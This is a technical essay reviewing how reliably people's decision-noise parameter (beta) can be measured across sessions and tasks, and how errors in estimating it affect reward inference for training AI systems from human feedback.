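Researchers in London tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart, on two tasks. One was a bandit task with four options whose chances of winning and losing points drifted over 200 trials. The other was a gambling task in which participants chose between a sure amount and a coin flip, with both amounts on the screen. The researchers first found roughly where each person was indifferent between the two, then asked questions close to that point. For the bandit task they estimated a "reward sensitivity", which multiplies the size of each reward and so has almost the same effect as β. Its ICC was 0.52, while the ICC for β in the gambling task was 0.80. The bandit model also had a lapse rate, with an ICC of 0.01. Estimates of the lapse rate were poor even in simulations, so a system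 could not use the estimate from one session to correct for a teacher's lapses in the next.

In the longest of these studies, *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (2024), Schurr, Reznik and colleagues asked 90 people to complete seven online tasks and a questionnaire about mood and daily habits every week for 12 weeks. ICCs for the parameters across all seven tasks ranged from just under 0.5 to 0.99. Two of the tasks had a softmax β and required no learning. In one, people chose between a risky and a safe lottery ticket, and in the other, between some money today and more later. A third task was a bandit task, where the closest equivalent of β is the weight that measures how strongly the estimated difference in value affects a person's choices.

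| Task | Does the person have to learn the payouts? | People analysed | ICC for β or its closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit, five weeks apart | Yes | 69 | 0.08 to 0.52 |
| Reversal, five weeks apart | Yes | 47 | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Drifting four-armed bandit, two weeks apart | Yes | 47 | 0.52 |
| Two-armed bandit, 12 weekly sessions | Yes | 66 | 0.49 |
| Sure amount or coin flip, two weeks apart | No | 49 | 0.80 |
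| Two lottery tickets, 12 weekly sessions | No | 47 | 0.90 or more |
| Money now or later, 12 weekly sessions | No | 67 | 0.91 |

This is fairly good news for calibration, because the reliable tasks are the ones that resemble a calibration task. That makes sense, since these tasks have no learning rate to estimate. However, the London researchers note that earlier studies of gambling tasks found reliabilities of only about 0.3 to 0.6 for β, and they suggest that tailoring the questions to each person may have helped their own study do better. Schurr and colleagues' lottery figures also exclude people who almost always took the safe ticket, because one model could not fit them together with everyone else, and a system with only one teacher can't exclude that teacher.

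The London researchers also tested whether a person's parameters from the first session could predict that person's choices in the second. In the gambling task, the model gave the options people chose an average probability of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, and a person's own parameters predicted better than either other people's or the group's average. In the bandit task, the average probability was 42%, compared with 25% for guessing. A person's own parameters again predicted better than other people's, but no better than the group's average, so testing people individually did not improve on assuming that everyone was typical.

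Two further studies of learning tasks found low reliability. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality (2025)* gave people three bandit-type tasks twice over six weeks. The weight people placed on estimated value had a consistency ICC of 0.11 in one task and 0.47 in the other two. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments (2023)* had people play many short rounds of a learning game and found an ICC of 0.34 for reward sensitivity. It describes such parameters as comparable in reliability to momentary states, such as moods.

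### Practice and mood

*Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of people keeping their rank while their values change. In the study's game, robots pass through a scanner, and the player has to learn which types to repair by pressing a key and which to leave alone. The researchers tested 103 people and invited them back after 3, 14 and 28 days. They fitted one sensitivity for robots that could win points and another for robots that could lose them, each of which acts as β in the choice rule.

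Both sensitivities almost tripled between the first session and the second, then levelled off. Yet the rank correlations between sessions averaged 0.90 for rewards and 0.97 for losses, and the ICCs were 0.87 and 0.96. The ICCs are this high partly because they were calculated with a separate group average for each session, which removes the rise that everyone shared. The test may be reliable enough for a psychologist comparing people, but a system that calibrated a teacher in the first session and used the result in the second would underestimate β by a factor of almost three.

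The players probably did not become three times as careful. Each robot that needed repair had a counterpart that did not, so players who noticed this could infer one answer from the other. Several said they had done something like this. The players were also right almost every time in the later sessions, and high values of β are hard to measure when people make so few mistakes. We can therefore be more confident that the fitted values rose than about how much they rose.

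Zorowitz and colleagues then redesigned the game to remove the shortcut. A new group of 110 people saw 24 robots 8 to 12 times each, instead of 8 robots 30 times each, and the make-up of the groups on screen was no longer predictable. The sensitivities still rose, but by much less, and the rank correlations were 0.98 and 0.95. A calibration test that a teacher will take more than once should have no pattern that the teacher can discover and reuse.

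Removing shortcuts may not be enough, because practice also affects tasks that have no right answers. In Schurr and colleagues' study, people's choices between money now and money later became less random over the weeks, as did their choices between lottery tickets. By their measure, practice accounted for 23% of the variation over time in β in the first task and 32% in the second. Zorowitz and colleagues recommend a full practice session before the one used for measurement, since their parameters were fairly stable afterwards. But Schurr and colleagues still found practice effects when they left out the first session, and they warn against assuming that performance settles after a session or two. The effects did shrink over time, so the fifth calibration should be a better guide to the sixth than the first is to the second.

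A reliability coefficient can look good despite a moderate practice effect. In Williams and colleagues' study, 150 people did a reversal task twice, about 12.5 days apart, and their average sensitivity to wins rose 22%, from 2.05 to 2.51. Given how much these people differed from one another, a rise of that size would lower an ICC of 0.75 to only about 0.68, even if the ICC counts changes in the average.

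Mood has smaller effects, and they don't all go in the same direction. When participants in Schurr and colleagues' study were in a better mood than usual, they chose more randomly between money now and money later, but had fewer lapses in a go/no-go task. Mood had no clear effect on β in the lottery task. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* found that stress and happiness were related to how fast people learned from losses in the bandit task, but found no evidence that they were related to β. A system therefore couldn't use a standard adjustment to correct β for a teacher's reported mood.

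### Poor fitting or real change

Low reliability could mean that the test measures β badly or that people's β really changes. A longer test will help if the measurement is poor, but if the teacher's β changes from day to day, the system needs to test more often.

Poor fitting is clearly part of the explanation. In the reversal task in the first table, the ICC rose from 0.01 to 0.61 when the researchers changed only the fitting method. The people and their choices were the same, so instability in the people can't have caused the near-zero ICC. Williams and colleagues also found poor reliability with maximum likelihood, but with a better method, the reliability of the parameters in their best softmax model ranged from poor to good.

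The same test and fitting method give an ICC of 0.90 for simulated people who never change and 0.61 for real people, so the fitting method's known errors can't explain the difference. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* concludes that its participants were learning and choosing differently in the second session. They may have switched strategies instead of changing their β. For example, someone might stop learning halfway through a session and stay with one option. If the fitted model assumes constant learning, that switch would appear as a change in its parameters.

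Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. They asked 39 people to predict the result of a lottery with help from a sometimes misleading adviser, then again two weeks later. The ICC for decision noise, their counterpart of β, was 0.56 after they removed one extreme value. They compared the retest results with parameter recovery, which they treat as an upper limit on reliability because simulated people don't change between the simulation and the fit. Recovery of decision noise was above 0.7. They attribute much of the gap between recovery and reliability across their parameters to real changes in people, such as in mood or motivation.

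This comparison probably overstates how much people changed, because a retest compares two estimates that both contain errors, whereas recovery compares one such estimate with the true value. If the errors in the two sessions are unrelated, the correlation between two tests of an unchanging person is the square of the recovery correlation. A recovery of 0.75 would then give a retest correlation of 0.56 even if nobody had changed, and 0.56 is the value that Karvelis and colleagues observed for decision noise. Simulating each person twice, as the researchers did for the first table, avoids this problem. The argument for change is stronger for one of their learning parameters, which had a recovery of 0.96 but a retest ICC below 0.5.

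Karvelis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent change may also come from a model that describes people badly. With two sessions, we can't distinguish random error from practice effects that differ from person to person. Karvelis and colleagues found good evidence that average decision noise stayed the same, but some people may have become more consistent while others became less so.

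*Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* (Brands, Knauth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result. Its 63 participants did a four-armed bandit task twice, once after taking tyrosine, a food supplement from which the body makes dopamine, and once after a placebo. The estimated correlation between people's β in the two sessions was −0.02. For two other parameters, which measured exploration and the tendency to repeat choices, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.65. Brands and colleagues warn that these correlations are not pure measures of reliability, because the supplement may have changed people's choices. It raised β slightly on average.

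A uniform effect of the supplement can't explain the result, though, because adding the same amount to everyone's β leaves the correlation unchanged. Tyrosine would have to affect people very differently, or their β would have to vary a great deal between sessions for other reasons. The experiment had no pair of placebo sessions, so we can't tell which happened. Ordinary measurement error is a less likely explanation, because the fitting program recovered β well in simulations. If tyrosine can reorder people's β values this much, coffee or a bad night's sleep might too, but this experiment alone doesn't show that.

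### Does joint fitting correct reliability or inflate it?

Reliability is usually higher when researchers fit both sessions together in one hierarchical model, which estimates how much people differ from one another and how much each person varies between sessions. In the London study, reliability rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for reward sensitivity and from 0.80 to 0.91 for β in the gambling task.

Supporters say that these higher figures are more accurate, because separate fits mistake measurement error for change in people. Critics worry that a model which knows that two sessions belong to the same person will make them look more alike than they are. Both can be right, since the two sides may be calculating different things. Suppose that β varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, that each person's β really changes between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each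 session measures it with an error of 1. After 12 sessions per person, we could calculate three different figures:

| What we compare across sessions | ICC |
|---|---|
| Estimates from fitting each session separately | 0.44 |
| People's actual β, free of measurement error | 0.80 |
| Best estimates for each session from a joint fit | about 0.95 |

The joint model can estimate the figure of 0.80 correctly if its assumptions hold, because it calculates the two kinds of variance directly. But it also pulls each session's estimate towards that person's average. This makes the individual estimates more accurate, but they vary too little from session to session, so an ICC calculated from them is too high.

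According to Karvelis and colleagues, simulations in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* found that calculating reliability inside the joint model was more accurate than fitting the sessions separately. The simulations also found that taking the individual estimates out of the joint model and computing an ICC from them inflated the result, so the London researchers avoided that method.

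The same problem may affect Schurr and colleagues' high figures. Their main model draws each person's weekly values from a distribution specific to that person. When they instead treated every session as if it came from a different person, every ICC fell, most into the poor range. They see this as evidence that the main model represents the data better. They also report that the main model gave ICCs close to 1 for simulated people who never change, and infer that lower values in real people reflect real change. But a model that pulls a person's weekly estimates toward each other would give a high ICC for stable people and could also give too high an ICC for people who change. The true reliability of β in their lottery task probably lies somewhere between the results of the two analyses.

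Joint fitting doesn't always raise reliability. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* fitted both sessions together, and the ICC for β rose from 0.53 to 0.59 in the reversal task but fell from 0.47 to 0.43 in the bandit task. The same method gave correlations above 0.98 for simulated people with constant parameters. If the real participants had been stable and had followed the model, joint fitting should have shown it, so this is some of the better evidence that something about them changed.

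Small samples make the dispute harder to settle. Williams and colleagues used their data from 150 people to simulate studies of different sizes and find how many people a study needs for its estimate of the share of variance between people to fall within five percentage points of the right answer in 80% of simulations. A study typically needed 68 people for the parameters of their best model and 167 for simpler measures such as accuracy. Several of the studies above had fewer than 50 participants, so a difference between ICCs of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, may be due to chance.

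The first row of the table above applies to a system with one teacher and one calibration session. The teacher's actual β may be fairly stable, with an ICC of 0.80, but the system gets only one noisy estimate of it. The test reduces the standard deviation of the system's uncertainty about the teacher's β in the next session only from 1.12 to 0.90.

### How uncertain the next estimate is

A retest correlation can be converted into a range for an individual teacher. If estimates have the same spread in both sessions, the uncertainty about the next estimate is

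standard deviation between people × √(1 − correlation²).

The simulated people in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, whose parameters followed the distribution found in real participants, had an average β of 5.3 with a standard deviation of 2.2. For a group like this, the uncertainty would be:

| Correlation between sessions | Uncertainty about a person's next estimate |
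|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the first test reduces the uncertainty about the next estimate only from 2.2 to 1.9. If a teacher's β is first estimated at 8, the best prediction for the next estimate is about 6.6, because an unusually high estimate is partly luck. The 95% range is 2.9 to 10.3. When two options differ in value by 0.4, a teacher with a β of 2.9 picks the better one 76% of the time, and a teacher with a β of 10.3 picks it 98% of the time, so the calibration hardly narrows down how much the system should trust this teacher.

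Averaging more sessions improves the prediction of the next estimate, but only to a limit. If the correlation between any two sessions is 0.5, the average of four earlier sessions predicts the next estimate with an uncertainty of 1.7. Even an unlimited number of earlier sessions would leave an uncertainty of 1.5, because half of the variance is specific to each session. How much this limit matters depends on whether that half is measurement error or real change, which is disputed. If it is all measurement error, the teacher's β is constant and the average of many sessions would estimate it precisely. If it is all real change, the average estimates only the teacher's usual β, and the system should include a few calibration questions in each teaching session instead of relying on last month's result.

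Predictions are more precise for tasks that display the payouts. With a correlation of 0.9 between sessions, a teacher whose first estimate is 8 would be predicted to get 7.7 the next time, with a 95% range from about 5.9 to 9.6. That might be precise enough for reward inference, although the calculation assumes that practice doesn't raise everyone's β between sessions.

### Measuring consistency without the softmax rule

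Some of the instability might come from the softmax rule rather than from the people. Economists also measure rationality by consistency with revealed preference, which does not depend on that rule. A person's choices are consistent if some fixed ranking of the outcomes could explain all of them. In a typical test, people divide a budget between two goods at changing prices, and the researcher looks for choices that contradict one another. When people choose between pairs of options, a contradiction is a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

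Counting cycles is useful for reward inference because the researcher doesn't need to know or assign any rewards. A teacher could rank summaries by their own taste, and cycles would still be a sign of noise. But the count is not very precise. Suppose teachers follow the softmax rule and compare sets of three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2. A teacher with a β of 1 produces a cycle in 13% of the sets, and a teacher with a β of 2 in 3%. With 20 sets, or 60 comparisons, the second teacher has a 57% chance of producing no cycles. If this teacher took the test twice without changing, one session would have no cycles and the other at least one about half the time.

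The count also doesn't distinguish β from the size of the rewards. A teacher with a β of 1 who cares twice as much about the outcomes would also produce cycles in 3% of the sets. A teacher can also be perfectly consistent for the wrong reason. Someone who always picks the longer summary without reading either one would never produce a cycle, and would get a perfect score every time they took the test.

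## Carrying the estimate over to the real teaching task

Calibration also requires β to carry over to a different task, which retesting on the same task can't check. If β is a trait of the person, a careful teacher is careful at every task and the system can use the estimate unchanged. If some tasks produce more errors in everyone, the system needs a conversion factor, which it could estimate from other teachers. But if people who are careful at one task are often careless at another, no single conversion factor will work for everyone. If β changes from question to question, a teacher has no single value to use in the new task.

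### The same people on three learning tasks

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. They analysed the 247 who completed all three and performed well enough in each. In the first task, people guessed which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and right guesses earned a reward 70% of the time. In the second, they looked for coins in two boxes. Only one box could contain coins at any time, and which one it was changed without warning. In the third, they learned which key went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate.

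The researchers measured decision noise as 1/β in the first two tasks and as a lapse rate in the third. They then tested how well a person's parameter in one task predicted the same parameter in another, after allowing for age. The coefficients below are in standard deviations:

| Pair of tasks | Decision noise | Learning rate after rewards | Learning rate after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies and boxes | 0.28 | 0.13 | not estimated |
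| Butterflies and pictures | 0.19 | 0.23 | not estimated |
| Boxes and pictures | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.12 |

So someone whose noise was one standard deviation above average with the butterflies would be about 0.28 standard deviations above average with the boxes. This link, the strongest in the table, accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people. Decision noise still carried over better overall than the learning rates. The learning rate after rewards carried over weakly between some tasks. People who learned quickly from failures in one task tended, if anything, to learn slowly from them in another.

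The values themselves did not carry over. Average noise was 0.095 with the butterflies (a β of about 10.5) and 0.33 with the boxes (a β of about 3). When two options differ in estimated value by 0.5, a person with a β of 10.5 picks the worse one about 0.5% of the time, and a person with a β of 3 does so 18% of the time. Both models counted a reward as 1 and its absence as 0, so a difference in nominal units can't explain this. The learning rates also differed between every pair of tasks in which the researchers estimated them. In general, the parameters varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

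People may have been adapting sensibly. Eckstein and colleagues point out that choices were noisiest in the task where the paying box kept changing, so trying the apparently worse box was often worthwhile. However, *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* found no effect on β from how quickly the underlying odds changed, although β was lower when outcomes were noisier. Some of the difference may also come from the models, because the model for the boxes allowed for a habit of repeating choices and for learning about the unopened box, and the model for the butterflies did not.

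The researchers tested whether poor measurement could explain the weak correlations between tasks by simulating people whose decision noise had the same standing relative to others in every task. For two of the three pairs of tasks, decision noise correlated significantly less in real people than in simulated ones. The correlation was not significantly lower for the third pair, butterflies and pictures, perhaps because estimation error made even perfect agreement hard to detect there.

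This was a lenient standard. Eckstein and colleagues explain in an appendix that they gave the simulated people each task's own average and spread, because behaviour would have made little sense otherwise. Perfect generalisation therefore only required people to keep the same rank across tasks, so a teacher could meet this standard with a β 3.5 times as high in one task as in another.

### Good recovery and reliability without transfer

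In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) checked recovery, reliability and transfer in the same group. They recruited 548 people online for five tasks and retested 115 of them after two weeks. People chose among four doors whose chances of winning and losing drifted, and between slot machines with fixed or variable payouts. They also chose between displayed gambles, decided whether a mental task was worth the points on offer, and judged the direction of moving dots for a possible reward.

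Recovery was excellent for most parameters, with correlations above 0.75 between known and fitted values. Average retest reliability was 0.43 with separate fits and 0.64 with joint fitting, though three of the dots task's four parameters had zero reliability by either method. Yet the two most closely related inverse temperatures, from the doors and the slot machines, correlated at only 0.23. Fitting both tasks together raised this to 0.35, with a 95% range from 0.26 to 0.43. Pike and colleagues treat 0.35 as an upper bound, and even at that value, one task's inverse temperature explains only about 12% of the variance in the other's.

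An initial analysis of the parameters from all five tasks suggested that the inverse temperatures clustered together, as we would expect if β were a trait. In the retest data, however, grouping the parameters by task fitted better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure, although neither grouping fitted well by the usual standards.

A person can have stable habits that are specific to one task, which is why good recovery and reliability don't guarantee transfer. Suppose that differences in estimated β come from three sources: P, lasting differences between people that apply to every task; S, lasting differences that apply to only one task; and E, measurement error and changes between sessions. If the sources are unrelated and equally large in both tasks, then

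retest correlation = (P + S) / (P + S + E),

correlation between tasks = P / (P + S + E).

If P is 0.3, S is 0.5 and E is 0.2, the retest correlation is 0.8 but the correlation between tasks is 0.3. A longer test reduces E, but even if E were zero, the correlation between tasks would rise only to 0.375. Parameter recovery is even less informative about transfer, because it concerns only the measurement error within E.

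### Where estimates do agree

*Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* is more encouraging, although its first results looked as bad as Pike and colleagues'. The weight people placed on estimated value, which plays the role of β, barely correlated across three bandit tasks, and one of the correlations was −0.17. The researchers suspected that their models were the problem. In one task, this weight traded off against a second parameter that had almost the same effect. In another, they had defined it as the difference between two conditions, and differences between noisy measurements are especially unreliable.

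With the redundant parameter removed and the weight taken from a single condition, the three tasks shared a common factor that accounted for 29% to 48% of the variance in each task's estimate. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.78 over six weeks, although the reliability of the individual tasks remained between about 0.4 and 0.6. Overcomplicated models may therefore have caused some earlier failures to find transfer.

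This suggests calibrating a teacher on several different tasks. The common factor implies correlations of about 0.37 between single tasks. If a fourth task were related to the others in the same way, the average β from three calibration tasks would correlate with the β for the fourth at about 0.49. An unlimited number of calibration tasks would raise this only to 0.61, because part of the β for the fourth task would be specific to that task.

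*Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* also compared noise across tasks. It found that people's sensitivity to positive feedback in a go/no-go task correlated at 0.47 with their sensitivity to positive feedback in a reversal task, but at −0.3 with their sensitivity to negative feedback in the reversal task. A system would therefore have to know which aspect of consistency the new task depends on.

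*People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity* reports much stronger agreement. It estimated the noise in 38 people's perceptual judgements and in their value judgements, and the two estimates correlated at 0.88. But the amount of noise clearly differed between the tasks for everyone, with 33 people noisier in their value judgements and five less noisy. The perceptual task would therefore have been a good guide to who was noisiest in the value task, but not to how noisy each person was.

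Part of what carries over may be general ability or effort, either of which could plausibly make a teacher consistent in many settings. In Eckstein and colleagues' data, people with less decision noise also tended to be more accurate, answer faster and miss fewer trials in all three tasks. In the exploration study, the common factor correlated at 0.37 with working memory. But working memory probably matters more when people have to remember past payouts than when two summaries are on the screen.

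### How teaching differs from a calibration task

None of these studies involved teaching, which differs more from a typical calibration task than two bandit tasks differ from each other. When a calibration task shows the points on the screen, a teacher's mistakes are mostly slips. A teacher comparing two summaries can also misjudge their quality, for example by missing a factual error.

Suppose one teacher's slips have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and another's have a standard deviation of 1. β is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the errors, so in calibration the first teacher's β is twice the second's. When judging summaries, both teachers also make errors about quality, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviations are 1.58 and 1.80. The first teacher's β is now only 14% higher than the second's and less than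 a third of its calibration value. Calibration measured a real and perhaps very stable difference between these teachers, but that difference hardly matters in the real task.

Tests that display all the rewards had the best retest results, but displaying the rewards may also make these tests poor guides to teaching. An experimenter can make calibration more realistic by having teachers work out the rewards themselves, but this brings back some of the measurement problems that displaying the rewards avoided.

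Besides the problem of converting points into units of summary quality, β per point may depend on the range of points on offer, even within calibration. A teacher might treat the largest gap in a session as equally important whatever its size. Doubling all the points would then leave the teacher's choices unchanged and halve the fitted β. An experimenter can easily check for this by repeating some questions with every reward doubled. If β per point falls by half, it depends on the test's range and should not be carried over.

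Expertise and fatigue affect the two kinds of error differently. A doctor may spot a dangerous mistake in a medical summary and miss an equally serious one in a legal summary, while making few slips in either. After several hours of work, the same doctor may start making slips in both. A few displayed-points questions during the day could reveal the slips, but not the doctor's weakness in law.

The type of feedback may change as well. Ghosal and colleagues recommend fitting β separately for each type, since some are harder to give than others. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six types of feedback across ten environments and warn that each type may have its own biases. However, they simulated all the feedback, so they couldn't measure how much one person's β changes between, for example, ratings and demonstrations.

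### Consistency from question to question

Studies of people comparing language-model outputs show that consistency also varies within the teaching task. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had asked themselves, one written with access to stored memories about them and one without. Ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers:

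| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
|---|---|
| One response "much" better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| One response "slightly" better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 (68%) |

This is close to what reward inference requires, because the participants were applying their own preferences and the researchers compared each person only with themselves. If people had a fixed chance of choosing their usual side, agreement of 74% would mean they chose it 85% of the time (log odds of about 1.7), and agreement of 59% would mean 71% (about 0.9). These figures may be somewhat low, because someone who called a pair "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent. With so few pairs, the difference between "much" and "slightly" could also be due to chance.

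The difference, if real, could arise with a constant β if the "much" pairs have about twice the reward gap of the "slightly" pairs. It could also arise with equal gaps if β is about twice as high for the "much" pairs. Repeating a question can't distinguish these explanations, because the answers reveal only the product of β and the reward gap.

Comparing agreement across topics raises the same problem. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts may have judged legal reports more carefully, but it is equally possible that they share more standards in law or that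 the legal reports differed more in quality.

A rough calculation suggests that β would be about 30% higher for law than for the arts. This assumes that the experts share the same values, that every pair has the same gap, and that the two sides of each pair win equally often. The agreement of 0.50 for law then means that each expert picks the better report about 85% of the time, and the 0.35 for the arts means about 80%. This difference in β is much smaller than the one Eckstein and colleagues found between tasks. But it is an average over many experts, and β could vary far more by topic for an individual whose expertise is in one field.

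The answer format matters too. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers left out one person who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements between any two of the remaining five, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well.

This pattern fits the idea that judgements are least certain when the options are close. It also means that the fitted β depends on whether close calls are included. If a teaching task offers a tie option and a system fits β only to the remaining answers, the fit leaves out many of the hardest choices, and the teacher will look more consistent than in a calibration test that forces a choice every time. The two tasks should therefore treat ties the same way.

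A system could in principle give every comparison its own β, but a single calibration score could not supply those values.

### What a transfer test would have to show

A convincing test needs a second task that resembles teaching but has rewards the experimenter knows. For example, the experimenter could plant different numbers of factual errors in otherwise similar summaries and pay teachers less for each error in the summary they choose. The teachers would have to find the errors themselves. The test could then run as follows:

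1. Fit β for each teacher in the usual calibration task, with the points on display.
2. Fit β for half of the teachers in the summary task, and use both sets of estimates to work out a conversion from one task to the other.
3. Apply this conversion to the other half's calibration results, and predict their choices between summaries.
4. Compare these predictions with ones that give every teacher the average β for the summary task.

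The last step is necessary because the estimate for an individual teacher may predict no better than the group's average, as happened with the bandit task in the London retest study. The conversion should also keep working with new topics, harder summaries and tired teachers. If it has to change each time, the experimenter has only shown that calibration works for one set of questions.

How strong the relationship has to be depends on how precisely the system needs to know β. Suppose that teachers' β values in the real task typically differ by about 50% (formally, log β has a standard deviation of 0.5) and that the system already knows the right conversion:

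| Correlation between calibration result and β in teaching | 95% range around the predicted β |
|---|---|
| 0 | within a factor of 2.7 |
| 0.35 | within a factor of 2.5 |
| 0.6 | within a factor of 2.2 |
| 0.88 | within a factor of 1.6 |
| 0.91 | within a factor of 1.5 |

With Pike and colleagues' joint correlation of 0.35, calibrating a teacher would be little better than using the group's average. To predict β within a factor of 1.5, the correlation would have to be about 0.91, slightly higher than the correlation of 0.88 between perceptual and value judgements.

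Planted errors also can't test how consistently teachers apply their own tastes. To test this, the experimenter could let teachers choose the summaries they prefer, add known payments to some of the options, and compare the resulting β per dollar with the one from the calibration task. This comparison works only if a dollar matters equally to the teacher in both tasks. But if such payments are practical during teaching, the system can use them to measure β directly and doesn't need an estimate from another task.

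## What a wrong estimate does to the inferred reward

A wrong β is sometimes harmless. It merely rescales the inferred rewards when the system learns from one teacher's comparisons, the teacher's β is constant, and nothing fixes the scale of the rewards. A system that only has to pick the best option would then make the same choice with any positive β.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for demonstrations. They assume unlimited data, so the system knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation. If the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, a system that assumes the wrong β still ranks every possible way of behaving in the right order. No other error in the choice rule is harmless in this sense. If the system only has to find the best behaviour, the softmax model works for any demonstrator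 who takes every action occasionally and the best ones most often.

Errors in other parameters can do more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, can make the inferred rewards nearly unrelated to the true ones. For example, suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a person who values a reward one step away at 90% of an immediate one, the two amounts cancel, so that person's behaviour would not reveal them. At 91%, the same detour has a total value of −10. This is a worst case, and a system that considers only modest rewards might rule it out. But a wrong β can't cause this kind of damage as long as the rewards are free to grow or shrink.

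### When the size of the rewards is fixed

A prior or a limit on the rewards removes that freedom. Suppose a system is told that the rewards of A and B differ by one unit, and it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that A is better. The teacher then picks B twice. If the teacher's β is 0.5, each choice shifts the odds towards B by a factor of 1.6, so they should end at 3.3 to 1 for A. If the system uses a β of 2 instead, each choice shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4, and they end at 6 to 1 for B. But a teacher with a β of 0.5 who values A more would pick B twice 14% of the time.

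Costs in fixed units have a similar effect. Suppose a teacher with a β of 2 per dollar values A at $1 more than B, and A costs $1.50 more to produce. The system should choose B. If it assumes a β of 1 per dollar, it will infer that A is worth $2 more and choose A, with a regret of 50 cents each time.

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point does not scale with the inferred reward. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, one answer is better by one unit of reward, and the penalty has a weight of 1, the trained model should give the better answer 73% of the time. If the system assumes half the teacher's true β, the inferred gap doubles and the share rises to 88%. Engineers can compensate by increasing the penalty's weight, so a wrong β may do little harm here if they choose that weight by looking at the results.

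### How two teachers can reverse a ranking

With several teachers, a wrong β can change which option looks best even if the overall size of the rewards is free. Suppose two teachers have the same values, but the first is careful and the second is hasty. The first compares A with B and the second compares C with B. The system assumes that both have a β of 1:

| | Teacher 1: A against B | Teacher 2: C against B |
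|---|---|---|
| True β | 2 | 0.5 |
| Prefers the first option | 73% | 65% |
| Log odds | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| True advantage over B | 0.5 | 1.24 |
| Inferred advantage with β = 1 | 1.0 | 0.62 |

C is the best option, but the system concludes that A is, and its regret is 0.74. More answers would only make it more certain that A is best. If it had overestimated both teachers' β by the same factor, it would have ranked the options correctly, because the ranking depends only on the ratio between the two values. The true ratio is 4 to 1, and the system would rank C first with any assumed ratio above about 1.6 to 1, so estimating each β to within a factor of 1.5 would be enough in this example. The system could also ask either teacher to compare A and C directly.

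The standard method makes this assumption about teachers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the method as assuming that every annotator's answers are equally noisy and fitting one reward function to all their answers. A common remedy is to fit a separate β for each annotator, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, points out that this still assumes each person's β is the same in every context.

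A single teacher can therefore cause the same reversal. The two columns of the table could describe one doctor who judges medical summaries carefully and legal ones hastily, or one person's comparisons and demonstrations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* allows the parameter to be zero or negative in some contexts. If a teacher's β is negative on some topic, a system that assumes any positive value will rank the options on that topic backwards.

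When people also have different values, careful answers can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer A, by 0.1, and 40% strongly prefer B, by 1. B is better on average. If everyone's β is 1, A wins only 42% of comparisons, so a system that pools the answers favours B, as it should. If everyone's β is 20, the first group picks A 88% of the time despite its slight preference, so A wins 53% of comparisons and the system wrongly favours A.

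*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses how much satisfaction can be lost by fitting one reward to people who want different things. It measures the loss as the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve and the average the trained model achieves. For the usual way of training on a pooled reward, this ratio is at least about β, even without a penalty for leaving the starting model. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β or have no limit. Estimating β correctly would not solve this problem, because the model would still be trained on one reward for everyone.

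### Overestimating and underestimating β

Ghosal and colleagues tested in simulation how much a wrong β matters when the size of the rewards is fixed. Their simulated people taught a system which colours to step on in a 10-by-10 grid. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one per colour. Their squares always added up to 1, so the system couldn't make up for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards.

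The system first fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback given under four known reward functions. It then had to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces. The researchers scored the result by normalised regret, which is 0 if the system acts as well as possible and 1 if it does no better than random. They compared the scores for the fitted β, a default of 1 and the true value.

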